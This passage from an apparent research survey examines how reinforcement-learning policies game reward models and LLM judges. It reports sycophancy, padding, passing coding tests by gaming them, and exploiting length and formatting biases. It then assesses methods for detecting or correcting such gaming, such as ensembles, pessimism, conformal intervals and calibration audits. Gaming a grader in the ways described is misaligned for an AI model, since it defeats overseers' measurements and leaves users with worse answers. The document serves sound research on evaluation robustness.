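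Detection dropped much further on kinds of gaming the Auditor had not been trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padding, and one trained on padding detected sycophancy, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. When an Auditor was trained on either of these and tested on coding, or the reverse, the AUC was 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. Gaming spread between tasks more easily than detection did. Training a Hacker only on coding raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one only on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming the coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. A policy could therefore acquire a kind of gaming that its developers had not prepared for and the Auditor had not been trained to detect.

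Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method targets misleading features in the reward model and may miss failures that come from the human comparisons. If people preferred flattering answers, the Auditor would learn to treat flattery as quality. The method also requires access to the reward model's internal features, which outside testers may not have.

### Known biases in judges

A tester can also check a grader against a list of known weaknesses without training anything. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench to test for 12 such weaknesses, including preferences for longer answers, attractive formatting, confident wording and whichever answer comes first. They began with pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. For each bias, they changed the pair or its presentation to favour the worse answer without altering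 its quality. The flip rate is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

The experiments covered 11 language models used as judges and seven reward models. Overall flip rates ranged from 10.2% to 42.4%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for the strongest judges in use now.

| Judge | Original accuracy | Overall flip rate | Flip rate for length | Flip rate for formatting |
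|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1% | 42.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 38.2% | 35.2% |

The last two rows are reward models with almost identical accuracy, but one flips twice as often as the other. Accuracy alone would give a developer no reason to choose the more robust one. Prometheus, trained specifically for judging, did worst of all 18.

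For the best judges, the flip rate partly measures inconsistency instead of bias. The changes turned 384 of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong but also 291 of its wrong verdicts right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. The Skywork model in the table had 288 flips in one direction and 243 in the other, a difference that chance could explain. Prometheus was clearly biased, with 1,251 flips from right to wrong and 352 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 66.1% to 46.1%.

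The benchmark may also understate some biases. After rewriting answers, Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, still agreed with the original human choice. This removes pairs whose quality had changed, but also any that Gemini misjudged because of the rewriting. The benchmark therefore probably underrepresents weaknesses that Gemini shares with the tested judges. Gold-model experiments have the same problem with shared errors.

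A low flip rate also provides no evidence about weaknesses outside the list. The rewriting model added one chosen feature at a time, but a policy can combine features during training, which will reinforce any combination that raises the score.

### Successful and failed searches

A search can refute a certificate. Suppose a certificate covers every best-of-N policy with N up to 100 and limits the loss of true reward to 0.05. It is refuted if trusted labels establish a larger loss at any one of those values of N. Finding one exploit may not be enough, because the certificate limits an average. Best-of-100 makes an output at most 100 times as probable, so an exploit that the base policy produces once in a billion outputs appears in at most one in ten million of the selected answers. The searcher has to find a covered policy that produces exploits often enough to raise the average loss above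 0.05.

A search that finds no gaming supports a certificate only to the extent that it was likely to find gaming if there was any. Suppose 17% of answers are gamed, always through confident false claims, and a test wrongly flags 6% of honest answers. The Evaluator Stress Test catches 14% of such claims, so an answer that passes it has a 16% chance of being gamed. If the test instead catches 72%, as Akter and colleagues' full system does, the chance falls to 6%.

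Testers can estimate these detection rates by planting known weaknesses in a grader and counting how many the searcher finds. The estimates may be too high, because people can plant only the kinds of weakness they already know about. A failed search is most convincing when the searcher is at least as capable as the policy, has at least as much access to the grader and makes at least as many attempts. Beigi and colleagues' Hacker, for example, started from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so its failure to find an exploit would be weak evidence that a much stronger policy would also fail. Developers therefore have to repeat the search whenever they train a more capable policy.

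## What a grader's own uncertainty estimates can show

Repeating a search for exploits whenever the policy changes takes a lot of work. If a grader could flag its unreliable scores, developers could discount them or check them by hand. Many methods attach an uncertainty estimate to each score, but these estimates measure different things, and optimisation can make them misleading.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

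Suppose a grader puts the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B at 50%. People may be divided, with thousands of comparisons between similar answers splitting evenly. Or the grader's training data may have contained no similar answers. A language model used as a judge may also pick A on one run and B on the next, because it samples its verdicts.

When people are evenly split, collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the 50% rate but doesn't remove the disagreement. The developer can reduce run-to-run noise, which a policy can't learn to exploit, by averaging several of the judge's scores for each answer.

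*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the term epistemic uncertainty for uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. This kind is the most relevant to gaming, because optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that annotators rarely or never compared.

None of these covers a mistake that annotators consistently taught the grader, such as a preference for flattery. More data would only make the grader more certain of it.

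### How the methods produce a number

An ensemble is a set of graders that differ in their random starting point or training data. The average of their scores is the grade, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. If five members score an answer 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the grade is 1.0 and the uncertainty is 0.16. To save computation, developers can train several small scoring networks on top of one shared language model. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs a single network several times, switching off random parts of it each time, and measures how much the score varies.

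The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so two reward models in an ensemble could agree on every comparison and still score the same answer ten points apart. Ensembles need a way to prevent this, and those in *RewardUQ* use a training penalty that pulls the scores towards zero.

Last-layer methods treat everything before the grader's final layer as fixed. They take the features that the earlier layers produce for an answer and apply the uncertainty formula that Scheid and colleagues used to choose comparisons for labelling. As in their work, the resulting estimate therefore omits uncertainty about qualities that the features don't represent.

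A novelty detector needs no labels. It measures how much an output differs from familiar ones, usually by the error of a second network trained to predict something about familiar outputs.

When a judge answers "True" or "False", developers can use the probability p that it gives to "True" to calculate the entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.33 when p is 0.9. They can also ask the judge to state its confidence. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that stated confidence is often too high and that estimates based on token probabilities can be biased and unstable.

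### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* compared dropout, a last-layer method, and two kinds of ensemble. Each method gives a score r and an uncertainty u, which are combined into a range of r ± βu, where β is a scaling factor. Suppose two answers score 1.5 and 1.0, and βu is 0.5 for both. The gap between them is then 0.5 but could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, so the chance that people prefer the first answer is 62%, with a range from 38% to 82%. A verdict counts as confident only if the two answers' ranges don't overlap, so this one isn't confident, because the ranges overlap between 1.0 and 1.5.

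The evaluation rewarded methods for being confident when right and penalised them for being confident when wrong. It used three training datasets, ranging from about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The last-layer method came first in most settings but fell behind an ensemble on one of the datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

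All the methods looked well calibrated. The average gap between predicted and actual preference rates was below 0.1, and the ranges had an error below 0.01. But the range error counts only cases where the actual rate falls outside the range, so a range from 0% to 100% would score perfectly. The tests also used a fixed benchmark, with no policy trained against the graders, so the results don't show how the estimates behave under optimisation.

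### Pessimism

Pessimism puts the estimate to use by choosing the output with the highest value of score minus uncertainty. Let S be an output's score, T its true reward and u its uncertainty, and suppose that S is never wrong by more than u. If ŷ is the chosen output and y* is the best one available, then

T(ŷ) ≥ S(ŷ) − u(ŷ) ≥ S(y*) − u(y*) ≥ T(y*) − 2u(y*).

The regret is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best output. The uncertainty about exploits doesn't appear in the bound, so a grader can be badly wrong about them as long as u is at least as large as the error.

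Suppose an exploit scores 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.6, and a good answer scores 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1. Subtracting the uncertainty gives pessimistic scores of 0.4 and 0.7, so the good answer wins. If the grader's uncertainty about the exploit is only 0.1, the exploit's pessimistic score is 0.9 and it wins. The guarantee fails because the uncertainty no longer covers the grader's error, and optimisation favours outputs whose score is too high and whose uncertainty is too low.

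### A pessimistic reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, built pessimism into the grader without calculating u. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly runs best-of-N against it, each time adjusting the model to lower the scores of the selected responses relative to those of responses from a reference policy. The model must still fit the human comparisons, so scores fall mainly where the comparisons allow it.

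Best-of-N with the resulting grader provably does nearly as well as best-of-N with any other grader in the same model class whose choices the data cover. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, M, and grows with C² + 1, where a larger C means poorer coverage. The proof assumes that some model in the class equals the true reward and that training finds the exact solution.

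The theorem's constants are large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, C is 1, and the term measuring the size of the model class is 10, the gap is at most 54/√M. Reducing this bound to 0.1 would take about 287,000 comparisons. For a neural network, the model-class term grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the bound is too large to be useful.

The experiments were more encouraging. Xu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had a larger language model compare its summaries with human-written ones.

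| Reward model | KL penalty in training | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy severely gamed the ordinary reward model but not the pessimistic one, even when it moved very far from the base policy. This is good evidence that pessimism can withstand training, at least on this task. The ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well, so pessimism added little quality. The theorem doesn't cover this result because it applies to best-of-N selection, not to trained policies. In best-of-N selection, the pessimistic model raised the win rate by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on N.

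*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on a fixed dataset can increase gaming when the policy later trains on fresh outputs. In its account, the policy quickly finds answers that fool some members of an ensemble, which raises the average score.

### A novelty penalty for best-of-N

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) developed a pessimistic form of best-of-N that uses a novelty detector. They froze a reward model and trained a small second network to predict its internal features on the base policy's own answers to GSM8K maths problems. The second network's squared error on a new answer measures how novel that answer is. The method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score.

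They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter language model and the OASST reward model, which Huang and colleagues had also found easy to game. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Novelty penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
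| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Combining the reward model's score with the penalty for unfamiliar answers worked best on the kind of problem the detector was trained on. On the harder problems, the penalty reduced the harm from using the reward model, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked better. A developer without correct answers to check against couldn't tell which situation applied or how heavily to weight the penalty.

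Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer was unfamiliar because it was long and didn't follow the required format. A wrong answer in the usual format would look familiar and could go unpenalized. The penalty would also lower the score of an excellent but unusual answer.

If the detector's network predicts too well, it also predicts the features of unfamiliar answers, which makes those answers harder to detect. Larger networks had about half the error of small ones on familiar answers but selected answers slightly less well. Random features never beat the best result from the reward model's own features.

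Yu and colleagues also proved that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting where the grader is exactly right about familiar features and unfamiliar features don't affect the true reward. These assumptions rule out confident errors on familiar outputs. They also make the grader's errors act like independent, normally distributed noise, which can't make best-of-N worse as N grows, so the theorem doesn't explain the drops in the table.

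### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles have a similar blind spot. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, with five training runs on each of five separately pretrained language models. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about optimised outputs. Two reward models built on different pretrained models picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

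Ensembles helped because their members differed. In summarization, the policy's win rate over the base policy was 85.3% with a single large reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five pretrained separately. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average seldom worked much better than using the average alone.

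The ensembles still did not prevent five kinds of gaming. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled their length and copied more from the original. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. The policies had moved far from the training data, and all the members extrapolated in the same wrong direction there.

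*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why averaging helps. When a grader is closer to the true reward on the base policy's outputs, more of the gain from optimising against it carries over to the true reward. An average of graders from several training runs can be closer than a grader from a single run, but averaging only removes errors that differ between runs.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose four judges all score an answer 0.9. Its true quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.2 with every judge overrating it by 0.7. The scores and the level of disagreement are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence can distinguish them. A fifth judge with the same error would also give the answer 0.9, so adding one wouldn't help.

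If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own noise looks like an error shared by all the others.

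They also bounded how much best-of-N overrates its winner on average, assuming that errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution. With N = 100, the bound is 3.0 standard deviations of a single judge's error when using one judge, 2.5 when using four judges equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and 1.5 when using four independent judges.

To turn such a bound into a certificate, a developer must estimate the judges' errors from outside labels. Afrin and Shihab tried this with 80 pairs of maths answers, and the bound was uninformative in all 855 cases. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs. The bounds cover a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors stay equally well behaved after each step, and they state that this condition can fail when a policy trains against the judges. In a separate test with five judges, subtracting the judges' disagreement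 from their average score did not measurably improve the selected answers.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses a judge's past errors to put a range around a new score, without assuming the errors follow a particular distribution. A developer collects answers that people have rated and records how far the judge's score was from each rating. With 99 answers and a target of ranges that contain the human rating 90% of the time, the developer takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8, a new score of 3.6 gets a range from 2.8 to 4.4.

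The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint probabilities. The new answer's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

Sheng and colleagues tested nine versions of the method, most of which adapt the interval's width to the judge's token probabilities. With GPT-4o mini scoring summaries from 1 to 5, one version's intervals contained the average human rating 91% to 94% of the time. They averaged 1.2 points wide for factual consistency and 2.9 for coherence. On four reasoning datasets, the widths were 3.0 to 3.8 out of a possible 4, so the intervals excluded very little. Another version's intervals contained the human rating only 69% of the time on one of those datasets, so a developer should check how often the intervals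 contain the human rating instead of relying on the theory.

Optimisation breaks exchangeability. Suppose 90% intervals are valid on the base policy's outputs, and the other 10% miss because the judge overrates those outputs. Suppose also that the overrated outputs score above all others and are equally common on every prompt. Best-of-N then returns an overrated output whenever the N draws include one.

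| N | Chance that the winner's interval misses, 90% intervals | Same chance, 99% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% |

At N = 16, the intervals are still right for 90% of the base policy's outputs but only 19% of the answers that users receive, a difference that no test on unselected outputs would reveal.

If N has a known limit, the developer can correct for the effect of selecting the winner. The winner's interval can miss only if at least one of the N intervals misses, so its miss rate is at most N times the original rate. For best-of-16, if each interval misses 0.625% of the time, the winner's interval misses at most 10% of the time. This requires at least 159 rated answers, and with exactly 159 the interval must be as wide as the largest error among them. A trained policy has no such limit, so the developer needs new intervals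 based on ratings of that policy's own outputs.

### Judges that abstain

A judge can also decline to give a verdict when it is uncertain. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, designed such a judge for factual questions. It first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If the entropy of its verdict is above a threshold, it searches the web and judges the answer again using the top three results. If the entropy of the new verdict is above a second threshold, it abstains.

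The method chooses the thresholds using cases with known answers. For each pair of thresholds, it counts the verdicts the judge would give and how many would be wrong, then calculates a 95% upper limit on the true error rate. If 40 of 500 verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 8% and the upper limit is about 10.3%, so that pair would meet a target of 15% but not 10%. Among the pairs that meet the target, the method chooses the one that lets the judge give the most verdicts.

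The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. In the main experiments, Badshah and colleagues instead searched many pairs on the same data, which can favour a pair that did well by chance. They also give a stricter version that corrects for the search. The average error rate in the main experiments stayed within the target for all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset.

Judges withheld many verdicts when the target error rate was strict. On TriviaQA, a judge with 14 billion parameters gave verdicts on 21% of one model's answers with a target of 5%, and on 78% with a target of 10%. On the harder Natural Questions, it gave almost none at either target. With a target of 20%, web search let a smaller judge give verdicts on 82% of Natural Questions answers, up from 7%. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches three months later on two datasets, many of the pages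 had changed, but the error rates stayed within their targets.

The guarantee holds only for the standard used to decide which answers are correct. In the main results, another language model judged correctness by comparing each answer with a reference answer. With that standard and a target of 15%, the larger judge gave verdicts on 56% of the Natural Questions answers. When only an exact match with the reference counted as correct, it gave no verdicts.

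The guarantee no longer holds once a policy is trained against the judge. Badshah and colleagues state that any change to the answering model requires new calibration, and every training step changes that model. Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 80% of a policy's answers and is confidently wrong about 4% of all answers because it accepts convincing falsehoods, so 5% of its verdicts are wrong. If training makes these falsehoods five times as common and the judge still gives verdicts on 80% of answers, 25% of its verdicts will be wrong. Its abstention rate would stay at 20%, so the judge's own output would not reveal the increase.

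When only accepted answers earn a reward, an abstention earns the policy nothing, so training favours answers that make the judge confident, whether or not they are true.

### Deciding where to look

Even an imperfect uncertainty estimate can help developers decide which outputs to check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 selected answers are exploits, and an ensemble disagrees strongly about 100 answers, 30 of which are exploits. A person who checks those 100 finds three times as many exploits as they would expect in a random sample of the same size. But 7.8% of the other 900 answers are also exploits, only slightly below the original 10%, so the lack of strong disagreement about those answers is little reason to trust them.

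Developers also have to test whether the uncertainty estimate helps. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and using it to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing at random. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the ensemble's members shared one pretrained model, which may explain the result.

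## Auditing model-graded results with trusted labels

Checking suspicious outputs can uncover exploits, but it doesn't measure how good a policy is overall. To measure that, experts can label a random sample of the policy's outputs, and developers can use these trusted labels to correct a judge's scores on a much larger set. The correction relies on the judge's errors on new outputs resembling its errors on the labelled ones. Optimising a policy against the judge can break that resemblance.

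### Two ways to correct a pass rate

Suppose a judge marks each answer as right or wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a share θ of the answers are truly right, the judge's pass rate is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

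θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, a pass rate of 80% corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.50/0.65, or 76.9%. The pass rate is too high because the judge wrongly passes more answers than it wrongly fails. If true accuracy were above 85.7%, the same judge's pass rate would be too low.

The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers.

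Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly:

estimate = average verdict on all outputs + average of (label − verdict) on labelled outputs.

In the same example, 1,000 labelled answers would include about 69 wrong ones that the judge passed and 38 right ones that it failed. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 3.1 points too high, and correcting for this again lowers 80% to 76.9%. The method also works when the judge gives scores on a scale. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the labels.

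### Uncertainty from both samples

A judge can grade a huge number of outputs, so the raw pass rate often looks very precise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an interval that also allows for uncertainty about the judge's errors. If n is the number of judged outputs, and experts have labelled m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is approximately

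[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀] / J².

More verdicts shrink only the first term. The table applies this formula and the corresponding formulas for the other methods to the example, with 10,000 verdicts and 200 randomly chosen labels.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 80.0% | ±0.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76.9% | ±6.3 points |
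| Prediction-powered inference | 76.9% | ±4.6 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 76.9% | ±4.3 points |
| The 200 labels alone | 76.9% | ±5.8 points |

The raw pass rate has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval does not contain the true value. Even with unlimited verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen margin would fall only to 6.2 points. The Rogan–Gladen margin is wider than the margin from the labels alone because the formula uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and leaves out how many of the 200 answers were right.

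Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Confidence intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except when it was near the few values where false passes and false failures cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as labels. The corrected intervals contained the true preference rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

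### How many labels a judge can save

With the best weight and unlimited verdicts, PPI++ multiplies the number of labels needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the example, ρ² is 0.47, so the judge's verdicts reduce the number of labels needed by almost half.

A judge that is no better than the model it grades cannot save more than half. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the judge's verdicts on its answers are also right 80% of the time. The most useful judge with that accuracy fails all of the wrong answers, which make up 20% of the total, and an equal number of right ones. Its ρ² is 0.375. For a model with accuracy θ above one half, the highest possible value is

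ρ² = (2θ − 1) / (2θ),

which is always below 0.5. The calculation assumes yes-or-no verdicts that are positively correlated with the truth. The limit matters most for the strongest models, since developers may have no better model to use as the judge.

Rogan–Gladen correction uses labels less efficiently. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can't beat the labels alone unless both exceed about 85%, whatever the true accuracy. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot comparisons was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

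In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. With a similar correction, using the judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The best result came from GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where auditing without the judge would have taken 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as auditing directly. A judge that passes nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are right, even if it rarely recognises a wrong one.

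These comparisons assume that developers can choose the best mix of right and wrong answers for measuring the judge's errors. Experts may have to label many extra answers to find enough wrong ones, and the calculation doesn't count those extra labels.

### Correcting a judge with few labels, or none

When labels are scarce, estimates of a judge's sensitivity and specificity can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the model's failure rate together, but restricts the error rates to a range suggested by the labels. For example, if the judge passed 6 of 20 wrong answers, its rate of passing wrong answers would be restricted to between about 21% and 43%.

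The range has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, so the method accepts some bias in return for less random variation. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The method is useful for a rough estimate from a few labels, but a certificate would also need a limit on the bias. If the policy later learned to get 60% of its wrong answers past the judge, a range based on the old labels would exclude the correct value.

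Some developers try to correct a known bias without any labels. If a judge prefers long answers, they add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the judge's choice between A and B depends on

(quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B),

where c measures the bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that comparisons alone cannot determine c. Suppose a long answer seems to be worth 1.5 and a short one 1.0, with the long answer one unit longer. The judge may be unbiased and the long answer better by 0.5. Or the judge may add 1.0 for length, in which case the long answer is worse by 0.5. Both explanations predict exactly the same choices.

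In 48 sets of real judges' comparisons, every value of c fitted equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. The software still returns a single value because it assumes that length and quality are unrelated. The correction improved rankings when that assumption was roughly true, but made them worse once the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

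Xu and colleagues offer two remedies. Developers can label a few answers and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. In their tests with at least ten labelled answers, no harmful correction passed this check, and they conclude that its error rate is at most 6%. Alternatively, developers can write the same content at two lengths. The two versions have the same quality by construction, so any preference between them reveals the bias. This second method works only if developers can vary the feature that triggers the bias without changing the quality.

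### Stale calibration

A correction measured on one policy can mislead when developers apply it to another. Suppose developers optimise the policy against the earlier judge, which had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The policy learns to write wrong answers that look right, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.40. The policy's true accuracy falls to 60%. The new pass rate is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40, or 81%.

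| | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.9% | 60.0% |
| Judge's pass rate | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference with the old labels | 76.9% | 77.9% |

The policy has lost 17 points of accuracy, but both corrected estimates show a small gain. Grading more answers would narrow the interval without fixing this error.

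Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a general formula for the error when developers use old error rates on a new policy:

error = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J,

where θ is the new policy's accuracy and J comes from the old error rates. Here that is 0.4 × 0.30 / 0.65, or 18.5 points.

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid if accuracy changes while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If accuracy had fallen to 60% and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, the pass rate would have been 69%. The formula would have given exactly 60%, while prediction-powered inference with the old labels would have given 65.9%. The formula therefore still works when a policy only makes more mistakes, but gaming changes the judge's error rates.

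A judge's error rates can differ greatly between models, even if neither was optimised against it. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro's biology questions, correcting both models' results with labels only for Qwen's answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as judge, the corrected results put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

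On the maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using PPI++ with separate labels for each model gave a difference of less than 1 point. In biology, the same approach gave the right direction but overstated Gemma's lead, with an interval of 9 to 20 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for every model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

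### Causal Judge Evaluation

Developers can also use new labels to check whether an old correction still works. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) built a procedure around this check in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. The procedure first calibrates the judge by learning, from labelled outputs of the base policy, what quality each score predicts.

The calibration uses isotonic regression, which fits the curve closest to the labels that never falls as the judge's score rises. If answers that the judge scored 0.7 had an average quality of 0.60 and those it scored 0.8 averaged 0.56, the method would assign both groups their combined average. The fitted values have the same average as the labels. In the recommended version, the prediction also uses the answer's length to correct for judges' bias toward long answers.

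To evaluate a new policy, developers generate fresh answers, have the judge score them, convert the scores to predicted quality with a calibration curve, and average the predictions. As in prediction-powered inference, they then add the average difference between the label and the prediction on the labelled answers, where each prediction comes from a curve fitted without that answer. To obtain an interval, they resample their data 2,000 times and refit the curve each time. Intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting raised this to about 95%.

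Landesberg and Narayan tested the procedure on 4,961 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Five policies answered all of them:

- a base policy, Llama 3.3 70B
- a clone of it with a different random seed
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
- the base model with a different system prompt
- the base model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

The judge was GPT-4.1-nano. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5, which they call the oracle, as the standard of truth. GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much and received the same grading instructions. The experiment therefore tested how well a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's. As in the gold-model experiments, it would not detect errors that the two models share.

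In 50 repetitions, 95% intervals around the raw judge scores never contained the GPT-5 average, while the calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time. These figures exclude the misleading policy, for which the calibration was not valid. The ranking results include all five policies. Calibration raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 90.9% to 94.4%, averaged over many sample sizes. With all the prompts and GPT-5 labels for 5% of them, 99% of pairs were ordered correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 grade everything.

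Landesberg and Narayan calculate that, for a single policy and the same budget, labelling about 17% of the prompts would have given the smallest error, so the cheapest design was not the most precise.

### The transport test

The calibration curve comes from the base policy's answers. To check whether it holds for another policy, developers label a random sample of that policy's answers and calculate each answer's residual, the label minus the predicted quality. If the average residual is zero, the curve gives the right average for the new policy. The transport test checks whether the sample's average residual is further from zero than chance would explain.

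The clone, the larger model and the model with the different system prompt all passed. The misleading policy failed with an average residual of −0.31 where scores range from 0 to 1, so the calibrated judge's scores for it were much too high. When a policy fails, Landesberg and Narayan recommend recalibrating with labels from that policy or not reporting an absolute score for it.

This shows that the test can catch a large failure of calibration, but the misleading policy was prompted to write bad answers, not optimised against the judge. A policy trained to raise the score might produce a smaller shift, or one concentrated in a few outputs.

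In a second experiment, several policies wrote programs for 257 problems, and unit tests, rather than a language model, determined which programs were correct. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was calibrated on programs written by GPT-4o. The calibration held for GPT-4o with two other prompts, but failed for deliberately faulty programs (residual −0.28) and for programs written by GPT-4o-mini itself (residual −0.065).

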